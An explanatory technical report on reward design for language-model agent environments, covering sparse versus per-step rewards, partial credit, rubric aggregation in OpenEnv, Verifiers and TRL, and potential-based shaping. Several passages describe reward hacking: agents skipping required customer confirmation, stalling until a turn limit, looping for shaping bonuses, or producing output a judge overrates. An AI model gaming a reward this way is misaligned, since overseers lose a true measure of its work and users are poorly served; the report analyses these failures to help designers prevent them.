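# Per-step reward shaping and sparse end-of-episode reward in agent evaluation environments

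## What per-step and end-of-episode rewards are

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts on something outside itself, called the environment, and receives a reward, which is a number that scores what it did. A training algorithm then adjusts the agent so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. In current work the agent is usually a large language model that calls tools, and the environment may be a Linux terminal, a simulated web shop or a company's order database. Whoever builds the environment has to decide whether the reward comes after every action or once, at the end of the attempt.

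A reset puts the environment in its starting state and gives the agent a first observation, such as a customer's opening message. The agent then chooses an action, and the environment carries it out and returns a new observation, a reward and a flag that marks whether the attempt has ended. If it hasn't, the agent chooses another action. Hugging Face's *Concepts*, a documentation page for the environment library OpenEnv, describes this loop. The result of every step has a field for the reward, even if the designer leaves it at zero until the last step.

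A few terms recur from here on. An episode is one attempt at a task, from the reset to success, failure, the agent's stopping or a time limit. A step, or turn, is one action together with the environment's response. The policy is the rule by which the agent chooses its next action; for a language-model agent, that is the model itself. The verifier is the program or model that checks the agent's work and produces the reward. Reward hacking means getting a high reward without doing what the designer meant the reward to measure. The return is the sum of the rewards in an episode, and the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks the later ones:

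$$G = R_1 + \gamma R_2 + \gamma^2 R_3 + \dots + \gamma^{T-1} R_T$$

Here $R_t$ is the reward after step $t$, and $T$ is the last step. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that nearly all training frameworks for language models set the discount factor γ to 1, which makes the return a plain sum. When the only reward comes at the end, a smaller γ makes success worth less the longer it takes, so the agent has a reason to finish in fewer steps.

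A sparse reward comes only at the end of an episode. *AdaStep* (2026) gives the usual formal definition, where $r_t = 0$ for every step before the last, and $r_T$ is 1 on success and 0 otherwise. A per-step reward can be non-zero after any step.

### An exchange in five subgoals

The example used throughout comes from *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark in which an agent handles customer-service requests. A second language model plays the customer, and the agent has database tools and a written policy to follow. In the retail part, a customer may want to swap an item from a delivered order. The policy requires the agent to authenticate the customer by email, or by name and zip code. The replacement must be an available variant of the same product, and the agent must list the details and get an explicit "yes" before it changes anything.

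That gives five subgoals: identify the customer, open the order, find the replacement, get confirmation, and write the correct exchange to the database. The sparse reward is 1 if the final database is correct and 0 if it is not. The dense version pays 0.2 the first time the agent meets each subgoal, so a perfect episode also adds up to 1. (τ-bench itself also requires the agent's messages to contain certain facts, such as a refund amount. The example leaves that out.)

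A perfect episode has the same return in the sparse and dense versions when γ = 1, but the returns differ when γ is below 1. Suppose a perfect episode takes ten steps and meets the subgoals at steps 2, 3, 5, 8 and 10. With γ = 0.95, the sparse return is 0.95⁹, about 0.63, while the dense return is about 0.80 because most of the reward arrives early.

Imperfect episodes are more interesting. Yao and colleagues print one in which a customer wants to exchange a keyboard and a thermostat from the same order. The agent authenticates him, opens the order, finds a suitable keyboard, gets his "yes" and writes the exchange. Only then does the thermostat come up. The policy allows one exchange per order, the second call returns an error, and the agent hands the customer over to a human. The database now holds one exchange where the correct outcome has two. Under the sparse reward this episode is worth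 nothing, and under the dense version it is worth 0.8. (If the fifth subgoal had been "an exchange call succeeds" rather than "the correct exchange is in the database", the failed episode would have earned the full 1.)

The sparse reward can also miss failures. Yao and colleagues point out that a reward of 1 may not mean the episode was successful, since an agent can make the right change to the database without asking the customer to confirm it.

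| Episode | Subgoals met | Sparse reward | Sum of per-step rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct exchange, every rule followed | 5 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Customer confirms, but the final database is wrong | 4 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Correct exchange, but the agent never asks for confirmation | 4 | 1 | 0.8 |

The last two rows have the same dense total, although one customer got what he asked for and the other did not. The sparse reward differs between those two rows but is the same for the first and third episodes, so neither reward is simply more informative than the other.

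A "correct" result can also be unreliable, because it means that the final database matches the one the benchmark's annotators specified, and annotators make mistakes. *J-tau* (2026), a Japanese counterpart to τ-bench, notes that τ-bench still contains tasks that are unsolvable or lack a single right answer, even after revisions.

### Two meanings of "dense"

Papers use "dense reward" to mean either rewards that arrive during the episode instead of only at its end, or a final score that can fall between 0 and 1, so that incomplete work earns something. This report calls the first "per-step reward" and the second "partial credit".

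*Learning to Present* (2026), which trains an agent to make slide decks, uses "dense" to mean that rewards arrive frequently. After each action, the agent receives the change in a quality score, $Q_{\text{new}} - Q_{\text{old}}$, plus a small bonus or penalty for whether the action worked. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026), whose full title includes "dense reward-based grading", uses the word to mean partial credit. It splits each terminal task into subtasks and scores an agent by the share it completes, whereas the older Terminal-Bench records only whether the task was solved. A grader could calculate the share of completed subtasks after the agent has stopped.

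Some papers use "dense" or "process reward" for rewards that are not given per step. *T1* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) trains a terminal agent with a "dense process reward" that counts how many of the verifier's individual checks pass and enters training as a single number at the final token of the episode. By the definitions used here, this is partial credit, not a per-step reward. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) applies "dense" to a score based on edit distance (how many character changes separate an output from the target), while acknowledging that the score gives no intermediate reward. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026) uses the term process rewards for both credit for subtasks completed in a failed attempt and feedback that reaches the training algorithm before a long episode ends. When a paper reports that dense rewards helped,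 it is worth checking whether it tested partial credit or per-step rewards.

Partial credit and per-step reward can each occur without the other. In the experiments of *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026), WebShop, a simulated online store, gives partial credit through a continuous matching score awarded once, at the end of the episode. ALFWorld, a household text game in the same experiments, has neither partial credit nor per-step reward, and gives 10 for success and 0 for failure. The exchange example would have per-step reward without partial credit if it kept the 0.2 rewards and added a final reward that brought the total to 1 for a correct database and 0 for a wrong one. An agent that met four subgoals and failed the fifth would receive 0.8 during the episode and −0.8 at the end. With γ = 1, the return could only be 0 or 1, even though rewards arrived throughout the episode.

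There is some evidence that the two properties have opposite effects. *Coverage, Not Targeting* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) used the retail tasks of τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. For each random seed, the researchers collected one batch of episodes and trained several copies of the same model on it, changing only the reward. The untrained model scored 0.522 on held-out environment checks. Training on the 0/1 outcome lowered the score to 0.484, while training on a graded final score, with credit shared equally among all turns, raised it to 0.563. The score was 0.510 when the credit from the same graded score went to the turns where the database had moved towards the goal.

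Partial credit helped, but placing the credit on particular turns undid the gain, in a small experiment with five seeds and a single update to the model. The gain disappeared because looking up a customer or an order changes nothing in the database, so a verifier that only compares database states has nothing to reward until the final write. In 98% of episodes, all the credit landed on one turn, although success took a chain of five to eight tool calls. The five-subgoal scheme also rewards look-ups, so this result is not direct evidence against it, but it does show that such a scheme needs a verifier that can read the agent's tool calls and messages as well as the database.

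### Who receives the number

If the exchange environment produces a reward of 0.2 when the agent finds the replacement, that number can go to the training algorithm, to the agent during the episode, or into the published score. Each use is a separate decision, though a single line of code can implement all three.

Intermediate rewards can help a training algorithm distinguish between failed attempts. Many algorithms learn by comparing several attempts at the same task, and if every attempt fails, a sparse reward gives all of them 0 and leaves nothing to compare. With the intermediate rewards of 0.2, an attempt that reached confirmation scores higher than one that never identified the customer. Wang and Ammanabrolu (2025), in *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, found that turn-level rewards sped up training, though performance and stability depended heavily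 on the choice of algorithm.

A language model knows about its reward only if the reward appears in its context, the text it reads before choosing an action. OpenEnv's documentation describes the reward as a training signal, but the library's basic observation object also has a reward field, so a program that pasted the whole object into the prompt would show the model its reward. In the exchange example, an agent that saw a reward of 0.2 after picking a keyboard would know it had picked the right one. Real customer-service software gives no such hint, so a test that includes it measures how well the agent works with the hint.

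The published score in τ-bench is the average of the 0/1 reward, or the pass rate, which is the share of episodes in which the agent fully completes the task. Publishing the average dense total instead can reverse the ranking of two agents. An agent that completes six exchanges in ten and fails to identify the customer in the other four scores 0.6 on both measures. Another agent that reaches confirmation every time but then always writes the wrong exchange has a pass rate of zero and an average dense total of 0.8.

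A number that suits a leaderboard can also be a poor one to train on, and a project can use different numbers for the two purposes. Yang, Shi and colleagues note that a batch of episodes uses hundreds of sandbox-hours, while a binary outcome gives only one bit of information per episode. Their first attempt with a binary reward never beat the supervised model they had started from. They trained on the count of passed checks but still reported the share of tasks fully resolved, which rose from 49.4% to 64.0% on Terminal-Bench 2.1.

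### Environments that both train and test

In practice, the same reward is often used for both training and evaluation, because the same environments are used for both. Prime Intellect's *Verifiers* is a library for building environments "to train and evaluate LLMs", and each environment consists of a set of tasks, the tools and scaffolding around the model, and a reward function. Prime Intellect also runs the Environments Hub, where people share these packages for both purposes. Hugging Face's *Exploring Environments Hub* found the benchmark terminal-bench listed there alongside environments for training on Wordle and the game 2048. Because the reward function comes with the package, someone who adds rewards of 0.2 to help a small model learn also changes the score that the next user gets when running the package as a test, unless the training reward and the test score are deliberately kept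 separate.

The reward used to train an agent is easy to keep separate from the test used to evaluate it. *Agentick* (2026), a benchmark for sequential decision-making, used the standard algorithm PPO to train some agents with dense rewards and others with a reward only at the end of each episode. It then evaluated all of them under the same protocol as commercial language models.

Sparse rewards need the same care when a benchmark becomes a training environment. τ-bench does not check whether the agent asked the user for confirmation. In a test, this causes a modest amount of error, because an agent occasionally skips the question and gets an undeserved point. In training, an agent that skips the question earns the same reward in fewer steps, which gives it a higher discounted return when γ is below 1.

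## How an environment computes a per-step reward

OpenEnv runs the environment as a server, separate from the program that runs the agent. When the agent looks up a customer by email in the exchange example, its program sends that action to the server. The server's step function carries out the look-up, builds an observation containing the customer's record, and passes the action and the observation to scoring code called a rubric. The rubric returns a number, which the step function writes into the observation's reward field. The agent's program then receives the observation, the reward and the end-of-episode flag, called "done". According to Hugging Face's *Core API*, the reward field is empty and the done flag is false by default, so a designer has to set them to give a reward or end the episode.

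Hugging Face's tutorial *Rubrics* defines a rubric as any function that takes an action and an observation and returns a number. A rubric can therefore score only facts contained in the action or the observation, unless the designer gives it its own access to the database.

### The exchange under four rubrics

Suppose the exchange environment has five rubrics, one for each subgoal. Each rubric returns 1 if the agent has met that subgoal so far and 0 if it hasn't. OpenEnv offers several ways to turn these scores into a reward.

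WeightedSum multiplies each score by a weight and adds the results, and the weights must sum to 1. If five subgoals have weights of 0.2 each, an agent that has identified the customer and opened the order gets 0.4. An episode with four subgoals met gets 0.8 whichever one is missing, but the training code can read the latest score of each small rubric by name, so a developer can log the scores separately.

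Gate returns 0 if a score is below a threshold and otherwise returns the score unchanged. A gate with a threshold of 1 around the weighted sum gives 0 until the agent has met all five subgoals, and then 1. This makes a sparse success test out of dense parts. It is stricter than τ-bench's own reward, because an agent that never asks for confirmation also gets 0. Lowering the threshold to 0.8 would let an episode with one missing subgoal keep its score of 0.8. Gates also defend against reward hacking.

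Sequential runs its checks in order and returns 0 as soon as one of them returns 0, without running the rest. The main benefit is lower cost. Customers say "yes" in many ways, so a designer might use a language model to judge whether the customer confirmed. If the database check comes first and the database only becomes correct at step ten, the judge runs once instead of ten times. However, Sequential doesn't check the order of the agent's actions. An agent that wrote the exchange to the database and got the customer's "yes" afterwards would pass both checks, although the shop's policy requires the "yes" first.

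TrajectoryRubric can catch that mistake because it stores every action and observation in the episode. It returns 0 by default until the done flag is true, then scores the whole record. For the exchange, it could give 1 only if the final database is correct and the customer said "yes" before the write.

After the episode ends, a TrajectoryRubric can also produce a reward for each step. The tutorial's example for a win-or-lose game copies the final score to every step. Another ready-made version multiplies the final score by γ once for each remaining step, so with γ = 0.95, the first step of a successful ten-step exchange gets 0.63 and the last gets 1. Every step of a failed exchange gets 0. Neither version distinguishes good steps from bad ones, because both calculate every reward from the final result.

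This rubric scores an episode only if the environment sets the done flag. If the training program enforces a turn limit that the environment doesn't track, an agent could fix the database and then reach that limit without the flag being set, and its reward would stay at 0.

Other frameworks compute the reward at other moments. *The ultimate guide to RL environments* (Kolavi, Tunstall and colleagues at Hugging Face, 2026) implements the same environment in six frameworks and describes four ways they handle reward. OpenEnv and Verifiers attach a rubric to the environment. ORS, from the company General Reasoning, sends a reward with every tool response. NVIDIA's NeMo Gym scores the whole episode in a separate call after it ends. SkyRL Gym and GEM leave the scoring code to the developer.

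### From step rewards to an episode score

An environment that returns a reward at each step needs a rule for combining those rewards into one score. Prime Intellect added support for OpenEnv environments to Verifiers in February 2026. The default rule, described in the feature's reference page, Verifiers' *OpenEnvEnv*, is to add up the rewards from all steps and count a missing reward as 0.

This assumes that each reward is an increment, meaning what the agent earned at that step alone. But each of the five small rubrics above returns 1 if the agent has met its subgoal *so far*, so their weighted sum is a running level, which stays at 0.4 for as long as the agent has met two subgoals. In the perfect ten-step episode, where the agent meets the subgoals at steps 2, 3, 5, 8 and 10, the levels are 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.4, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.8, 0.8 and 1, which add up to 5.4. An agent that gets as far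 as confirmation at step 8, then chats with the customer until step 20 and never writes the exchange, would score 13.2.

It is easy to count the same progress more than once, because OpenEnv's own tutorial rewards the current state rather than the change since the last step. Its sample coding environment scores the current code after every attempt, with a maximum of 1. Verifiers adds these scores together by default, so an agent that submitted the same perfect code three times would score 3.

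TRL, Hugging Face's training library, has a different convention. The recipe that Hugging Face recommends stores the reward after each step in the same variable, so each new reward overwrites the one before and only the last survives. The two conventions disagree about the same perfect exchange:

| What the environment returns after each step | Sum of all steps (Verifiers default) | Last step only (TRL recipe) |
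|---|---|---|
| 0.2 when the agent first meets a subgoal | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Share of subgoals met so far | 5.4 | 1.0 |
| 0 until the end, then 1 for success | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Only the sparse reward gets the same score under both rules, so a designer who wants per-step rewards has to know which rule the training program applies. Verifiers documents a short replacement for its default rule that keeps only the last step's reward.

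The sum is also undiscounted, and a step that earned nothing counts the same as a step whose reward the designer forgot to set.

### Scoring rules inside MiniWoB++

MiniWoB++ is an older benchmark of short browser tasks, such as clicking numbers in ascending order. Its reward is sparse in time, staying at 0 until the episode ends and then taking a value from −1 to 1. According to Farama Foundation's *Reward*, a page in the benchmark's documentation, this final value can reflect both correctness and speed, because the original rule scales any positive reward by the time left on the clock. Some tasks also give partial credit.

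Researchers can choose among four "reward processors". The original one is the default and keeps both the time scaling and the partial credit. The raw one drops the time scaling. The binary one drops both and returns either 1 or −1. The thresholded one also ignores time, but counts a partial reward as a full success if it reaches a value that the researcher sets. Here are two attempts that each finish with half the time left, with the threshold at 0.5:

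| Answer | Original | Raw | Binary | Thresholded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully correct | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Worth 0.6 in partial credit | 0.3 | 0.6 | −1 | 1 |

One setting determines whether the second attempt counts as a success, a failure or something in between. According to the documentation, most earlier publications used the binary reward, which isn't the default. Average rewards under the default setting therefore aren't comparable with the averages in those publications. The default would make a slow model look worse than it is, even if every answer was right. Under the binary reward, failures count as −1, so an agent that solves half the tasks averages 0, not 0.5.

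### Where the signal comes from

Rubrics and processors only combine numbers, so designers need another source to establish whether the agent found the right order or got a real "yes". They have four main options.

**Checks on the environment's state** read the database, files or session data directly. They take little compute and return the same result every time, but someone has to write them for each task, and they need access that an outsider doesn't have on a live website. According to the survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026), simple string matching often can't determine whether an agent has finished a task in an operating system or on the web. Tool-based environments often run a known correct sequence of calls and compare its final state with the agent's.

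Language models can now write these state checks. In *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites* (2026), a model writes each task together with a validation program. The program first confirms that the task is possible, then supplies the conditions for success. The system evaluates those conditions once, on the final state, and returns a binary reward. To get a per-step reward, a designer has to write conditions for the intermediate states and test them after every step.

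State checks give the wrong result when success leaves the state unchanged, as with the look-ups in the exchange, or changes it in an unexpected way. *Agent World Model* (2026) describes a case in which an agent tries to create a routine and the database looks identical before and after. A strict check that requires a change reports a failure, although the record of the episode shows that the agent did what the task required. To address this, the system gives a language-model judge both the evidence from the code and the record of the episode.

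The checks can also contain bugs. In Microsoft's *Echoverse*, a set of synthetic worlds for training computer-use agents, developers use each graded run to fix defects in the world, the task or the verifier, and they use the remaining failures as training data. According to *Echoverse TechReport 2* (2026), developers repair the world before they trust the model's failures, and they never weaken a goal to raise a pass rate.

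**Surface events** are clicks, typed text and page visits. An environment can record them from the browser with very little overhead, even when it can't access the website's database. But a click doesn't show whether the action succeeded. An agent that presses "Confirm exchange" produces the same click whether the server accepts or rejects the exchange.

**A language-model judge** can assess things that code can't, such as whether the customer's reply was a clear "yes". Some work has no simpler option. Hugging Face's *QED Math Environment*, for example, uses a judge to grade mathematical proofs from 0 to 7. Cost is the main obstacle to using a judge at every step. Kolavi and colleagues give the example of a training batch with 64 prompts and eight attempts at each, or 512 environments running at once. If each episode had ten steps, scoring every step would take 5,120 judge calls per model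 update, compared with 512 for scoring only the end.

A judge may also give different scores to the same text, so Hugging Face recommends storing its scores and making its output as repeatable as possible. Its score is based only on what it reads, so a convincing page or message can earn reward when the underlying data is wrong. Kolavi and colleagues add that agents trained against a judge can learn to produce outputs that this judge overrates and a stricter judge would score lower.

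**A process reward model** is trained in advance to score individual steps. Its training data may be human ratings of steps, or estimates of how often an agent succeeds when it continues from a given point. Most of the cost comes before the agent's training starts, and each score is then usually cheaper than a call to a large general-purpose judge. Like a judge, the model can use only the text or images in its input. Its scores also become less reliable as the agent learns to behave in ways that the episodes in the model's training data didn't contain.

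### Progress predicates in synthetic websites

A study of synthetic web environments from August 2026 compared three of these sources: state checks, surface events and a judge. The researchers had a language model generate 500 websites of 15 to 30 pages each, in six domains including shops, banks and government services. Many of the sites were broken, and only 48.6% of the tasks could be completed until automatic checks and repairs raised that to 94.8%. Because the repair system used this same measure, the researchers also ran a separately written checker, which found 92.9% of tasks feasible, and replayed a sample by hand, which gave 91.7%.

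One task was to buy a wireless mouse for under $30. On the original site, the product list gave the price as $24.99, but the product page gave it as $34.99. The "Add to cart" button changed the visible page without adding anything to the cart's database record, and no button could set the order's status to "placed", which was the condition for success. As a result, no agent could have earned a reward for success, though one rewarded for clicks would still have earned something.

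Each task has a completion constraint $C$, which is a condition that the website's state must satisfy. The researchers break it down into progress predicates. A predicate $\phi_i$ is a yes-or-no test that returns 1 or 0, and in practice it is a database query, a check of the session data or a test of what the page displays. For the mouse, the predicates test whether

- the agent has visited the right product,
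- its price fits the limit,
- the right item is in the cart,
- the checkout form is valid, and
- the order's status is "placed".

Progress in state $s$ is the weighted share of predicates that hold:

$$\Psi(s) = \frac{\sum_i w_i\,\phi_i(s)}{\sum_i w_i}$$

The reward for step $k$, which takes the website from state $s_k$ to state $s_{k+1}$, has four parts:

$$r_k = \mathbf{1}[C(s_{k+1}) = 1] + \alpha\,\big(\Psi(s_{k+1}) - \Psi(s_k)\big) - \beta\,\epsilon_k - \eta$$

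The first term is 1 if the task is now complete and 0 otherwise. The second is the change in progress, scaled by α. The third subtracts β if the website rejected an invalid change to its data (in which case $\epsilon_k$ is 1), and η is a small penalty for every step.

If the five predicates have equal weights and α is 1, the agent earns 0.2 for putting the right mouse in the cart and loses 0.2 for taking it out. An agent that keeps doing both earns no net progress reward and still incurs the step penalty each time. Because the formula rewards the change in progress, the progress rewards over an episode sum to α times the difference between final and initial progress. The agent sees the web page and the instruction but never the predicates or the database, so the reward goes only to the training algorithm.

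The agent, trained with PPO, was a small network with under 10 million parameters, not a language model. On synthetic websites that it hadn't trained on, it completed 58.7% of tasks with the progress reward and 42.6% without it. The researchers also compared the full reward with a reward for final success alone on outside benchmarks. The full reward raised the success rate from 48.5% to 55.4% on MiniWoB++ and from 37.2% to 43.8% on WebShop. On WebArena, a benchmark of realistic websites, the rate rose from 14.7% to 18.6%, but the 95% confidence intervals overlap.

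Whether the websites worked mattered at least as much as the reward. When the researchers kept the progress reward but removed the check for impossible tasks, success on the synthetic sites fell to 38.5%, lower than without the progress reward. On unrepaired sites, progress rewards helped only a little and introduced a new failure, in which the agent earned a high progress score on a task it hadn't completed.

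### Does progress predict success?

A progress reward is useful only if episodes with more progress are more likely to succeed. Appendix C.4 of the study tests this on episodes from partly trained agents. It compares the state-based reward with a surface reward for visible changes, such as clicks and form edits, and with a language-model judge that scores partial completion from the rendered page.

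The test has several measures. A calibration curve plots the final progress score against the share of episodes that succeeded, and for a well-calibrated score the two match. Expected calibration error sorts episodes into groups with similar scores and averages the gap between score and success rate across the groups. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher score than a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Spearman correlation measures how well a ranking by score agrees with a ranking by success. The high-progress failure rate is the share of high-scoring episodes that failed:

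$$\text{HPF} = \Pr\big(C(s_H) = 0 \mid \Psi(s_H) > 0.8\big)$$

Here $s_H$ is the final state. If 100 episodes end with progress above 0.8 and 15 of them fail the task, the rate is 15%.

The state-based reward did best. Episodes with a final progress score of 0.7 succeeded roughly 70% of the time, and the success rate rose almost steadily from the lowest tenth of scores to the highest. The state-based reward also had a much lower high-progress failure rate than the surface reward or the judge. The surface reward greatly overestimated progress, giving high scores to many episodes that had met none of the conditions in the database. The judge did better than the surface reward, but it overestimated progress when the page looked right but the hidden data was wrong.

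However, the comparison's design favours the state-based reward. The predicates and the success test come from the same completion constraint and are checked against the same database, while the judge has to infer progress and success from the page. If the constraint left out something the user cared about, as τ-bench leaves out the customer's confirmation, the measures of progress and success would still agree, but both would be wrong.

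The 70% figure is also a little odd, because the study describes each predicate as a necessary intermediate condition. If every predicate had to hold at the end, an episode with a final score of 0.7 could never succeed. Some predicates must therefore be able to lapse, or an agent must be able to bypass them. For example, a checkout form may be valid just before the agent submits it and empty just after. An agent that placed the order correctly would then lose the progress reward for the form as it finished the task.

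The 0.8 cut-off can also exclude near misses. With five equally weighted predicates, an agent that does everything except place the order scores exactly 0.8. The high-progress failure rate only counts failures that score above 0.8, so it omits that episode. With ten equally weighted predicates, the same failure would score 0.9 and be counted. This makes it hard to compare tasks with different numbers of predicates on this measure, unless the weights compensate for the difference.

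## When added rewards leave the best policy unchanged

On the synthetic websites, an agent that puts a mouse in the cart and takes it out again gains no net progress reward. This is one case of a general result about which rewards a designer can add without changing the best policy.

A careless addition can change it. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides, describes an agent that moves along a row of states towards a goal. Every move costs 1, and reaching the goal pays 100. To speed up learning, a designer adds 3 for every move towards the goal. A move forwards now earns 2 and a move back still costs 1, so going forwards and back again earns 1. Without discounting, an agent that repeats this for long enough earns more than one that goes to the goal. (Researchers had already seen a simulated bicycle ride in circles for much the same reason.)

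The designer can fix this by subtracting 3 from the reward for every move back. Going forwards and back then gives a total reward of −2, as it did before the designer added anything. Equivalently, the designer assigns the states the values 0, 3, 6 and 9 in order, and adds the new state's value minus the old state's value to the reward for each move. A function that assigns a value to every state in this way is called a potential, written Φ.

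### The theorem and its proof

A state $s$ contains everything about the situation that affects what can happen next. In the exchange example, that means the database and the conversation so far. The agent takes an action $a$, and the environment moves to a new state $s'$ and pays the original reward $R(s, a, s')$. A designer who shapes the reward adds a second number, $F$, to each step. The shaping is potential-based if there is some function Φ for which

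$$F(s, a, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that shaping of this form doesn't change which policies are optimal, meaning which have the highest possible expected return. The result holds for any function Φ of the state, even a badly chosen one, and however the environment responds to the agent's actions.

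The proof is short. For an episode of three steps that passes through states $s_0$, $s_1$, $s_2$ and $s_3$, the discounted shaping rewards add up to

$$\big[\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)\big] + \gamma\big[\gamma\Phi(s_2) - \Phi(s_1)\big] + \gamma^2\big[\gamma\Phi(s_3) - \Phi(s_2)\big]$$

The first bracket contains $+\gamma\Phi(s_1)$ and the next contributes $-\gamma\Phi(s_1)$, so these cancel. The two terms in $\gamma^2\Phi(s_2)$ cancel as well. Only the ends remain, $\gamma^3\Phi(s_3) - \Phi(s_0)$. The same thing happens for any number of steps $T$, so if $G$ is the original return and $G'$ is the return with shaping,

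$$G' = G + \gamma^T\,\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

If the episode never ends, γ is below 1, and Φ is bounded, then $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$ approaches zero as $T$ grows, which leaves $G' = G - \Phi(s_0)$. The agent doesn't choose its starting state, so every policy's return from a given start changes by the same amount.

This preserves the ranking of all policies, not only which one is best. The same subtraction applies from any state in the middle of an episode, so near-optimal policies stay near-optimal, as Klassen points out. A policy that falls 0.1 short of the best possible return with shaping also falls 0.1 short without it.

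The γ inside $F$ has to match the discount factor that the training algorithm uses. According to *Shaping* (Parr, 2024), practitioners sometimes leave it out and use the plain difference $\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$. When γ is below 1, that difference equals the safe shaping reward plus a bonus of $(1-\gamma)\Phi(s')$, which the agent receives on every step. With γ = 0.95 and a potential of 0.8, the bonus is 0.04 for each step spent in that state, so the agent has a reason to reach a promising state early and stay there. The formula for the synthetic websites uses plain differences, so it fits the theorem only if γ = 1, and even then it matters how the episode ends.

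### What happens when an episode ends

Episodes in most agent environments end after a finite number of steps, so the term $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$ doesn't shrink to zero. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) showed that this term can change the best policy, because the agent's actions determine which state the episode ends in.

His example has two endings, both one step from a state with a potential of 0. The good ending has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10, while the bad ending has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000. With γ = 1, the shaped reward is 110 for the good ending and 1,000 for the bad one, so an agent that maximises it picks the bad ending. The same happens for any γ above 10/99, or about 0.1.

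Setting Φ to zero wherever an episode ends restores the two endings' original values of 100 and 0.

The never-ending version of the proof does not need the rule that the final potential is zero. Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022), in *Calculus on MDPs*, note that an ending can be treated as a state that the agent stays in forever. Each step there earns a shaping reward of $\gamma\Phi - \Phi$, a small loss if Φ is positive, and the discounted rewards add up to exactly $-\Phi$, which cancels the potential of the final state. A real training program stops at the end of the episode, so the agent never receives these rewards. Setting the final potential to zero makes the same correction all at once, on the last step.

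Leaving out the shaping reward on the last step is not enough to keep the best policy unchanged. Grześ had suggested this in his doctoral thesis, and his 2017 paper explains why it fails. Without the last one, the shaping rewards add up to the potential of the second-to-last state minus the starting potential, so the total still depends on where the agent is just before the episode ends. An agent that reaches a high-potential state and then ends the episode keeps all the shaping reward it has collected.

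With γ = 1, a designer can also give every ending the same non-zero potential, since this adds the same constant to every episode. This doesn't work when γ is below 1, because a constant $C$ at the end of a $T$-step episode is worth $\gamma^T C$ at the start. A positive $C$ then rewards the agent for finishing quickly, whether or not it has done the task.

A time limit also counts as an ending, so Grześ requires a potential of zero in whatever state the agent occupies at the cutoff. The same state can keep its usual potential when an agent passes through it in the middle of another episode. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Müller and Kudenko, 2025) makes the same point about step limits.

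This rule is easy to break by accident. Suppose the exchange environment uses the share of subgoals met as its potential, with γ = 1, and correctly sets the potential to zero when the agent finishes. But the training program stops every episode after 20 steps without signaling this to the environment. An agent has met four of five subgoals and has a 60% chance of writing the correct exchange. If it tries, its expected total is 0.6. If it chats with the customer until step 20, it keeps the 0.8 it has collected, so stalling gives a higher total. To prevent this, either the environment has to track the step limit, or the training program has to subtract γ times the last state's potential from the final reward.

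### Why safe shaping gives no partial credit

In the exchange example, the task reward is 1 for a correct database and 0 otherwise, γ is 1, and Φ is the share of subgoals met. The agent therefore gains 0.2 each time it first meets a subgoal. Handling the ending properly means setting the potential to zero on the last step, so the agent then loses the shaping reward it has accumulated.

| Episode | Shaping before the last step | Shaping on the last step | Task reward | Total |
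|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct exchange | +0.8 | −0.8 | 1 | 1 |
| Four subgoals, then quits | +0.8 | −0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Identifies the customer, then quits | +0.2 | −0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Does nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The agent that quits after four subgoals ends with the same total as the agent that did nothing. (The fifth subgoal never earns its 0.2 here, because writing the exchange ends the episode.)

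The result doesn't depend on these particular subgoals. If the potential is zero at the start and end, the shaping rewards add up to zero in every episode, so the average shaped total over many episodes is just the pass rate. This kind of shaping therefore can't make a benchmark score reflect incomplete work. If an episode total does reflect incomplete work, the added rewards haven't cancelled, and the total may rank policies differently from the success criterion.

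The cancellation also requires the program to add the rewards up correctly. Verifiers takes a plain sum by default, which gives the totals in the table. If the designer builds the shaping with γ = 0.95 but the program takes a plain sum, the perfect ten-step exchange scores 0.78 instead of 1, because every step spent at a positive potential lowers the total slightly. The TRL recipe has a worse effect because it keeps only the last reward. A correct exchange then scores 0.2, an agent that quits after four subgoals scores −0.8, and an agent that does nothing scores 0. Under that rule, an agent would score better by ignoring the customer than by attempting an exchange, unless its final step succeeded more than 80% of the time.

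### A safe route and a risky route

Suppose an agent can handle an exchange in two ways. On the safe route, it always gets the customer's "yes" but never writes the exchange, so it meets four of the five subgoals every time. On the risky route, it uses a tool that meets all five subgoals 60% of the time and otherwise crashes with none of them met. The expected totals, with γ = 1, depend on the reward:

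| Reward | Safe route | Risky route |
|---|---|---|
| Success only | 0 | 0.6 |
| Success plus potential-based shaping | 0 | 0.6 |
| Partial credit (share of subgoals met) | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Success plus 0.2 per subgoal, which the agent keeps | 0.8 | 1.2 |

An agent that maximises partial credit takes the safe route and never completes an exchange, because partial credit favours the risky route only if the tool works more than 80% of the time. An agent that maximises success takes the risky route, and shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged doesn't alter that choice.

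The last row rewards subgoals and still ranks the risky route first, but only if the tool works more than 40% of the time. Here it works 60% of the time. At 30%, the risky route would score 0.6 and lose to the safe route's 0.8, even though it would still be the only way to complete any exchanges.

The reward on the synthetic websites has this form, because it gives 1 for success plus α times the agent's final progress. Ignoring the penalties, the threshold is 40% when α is 1 and about 7% when α is 0.1. A smaller α makes a reversal less likely, but a hard enough task can still cause one.

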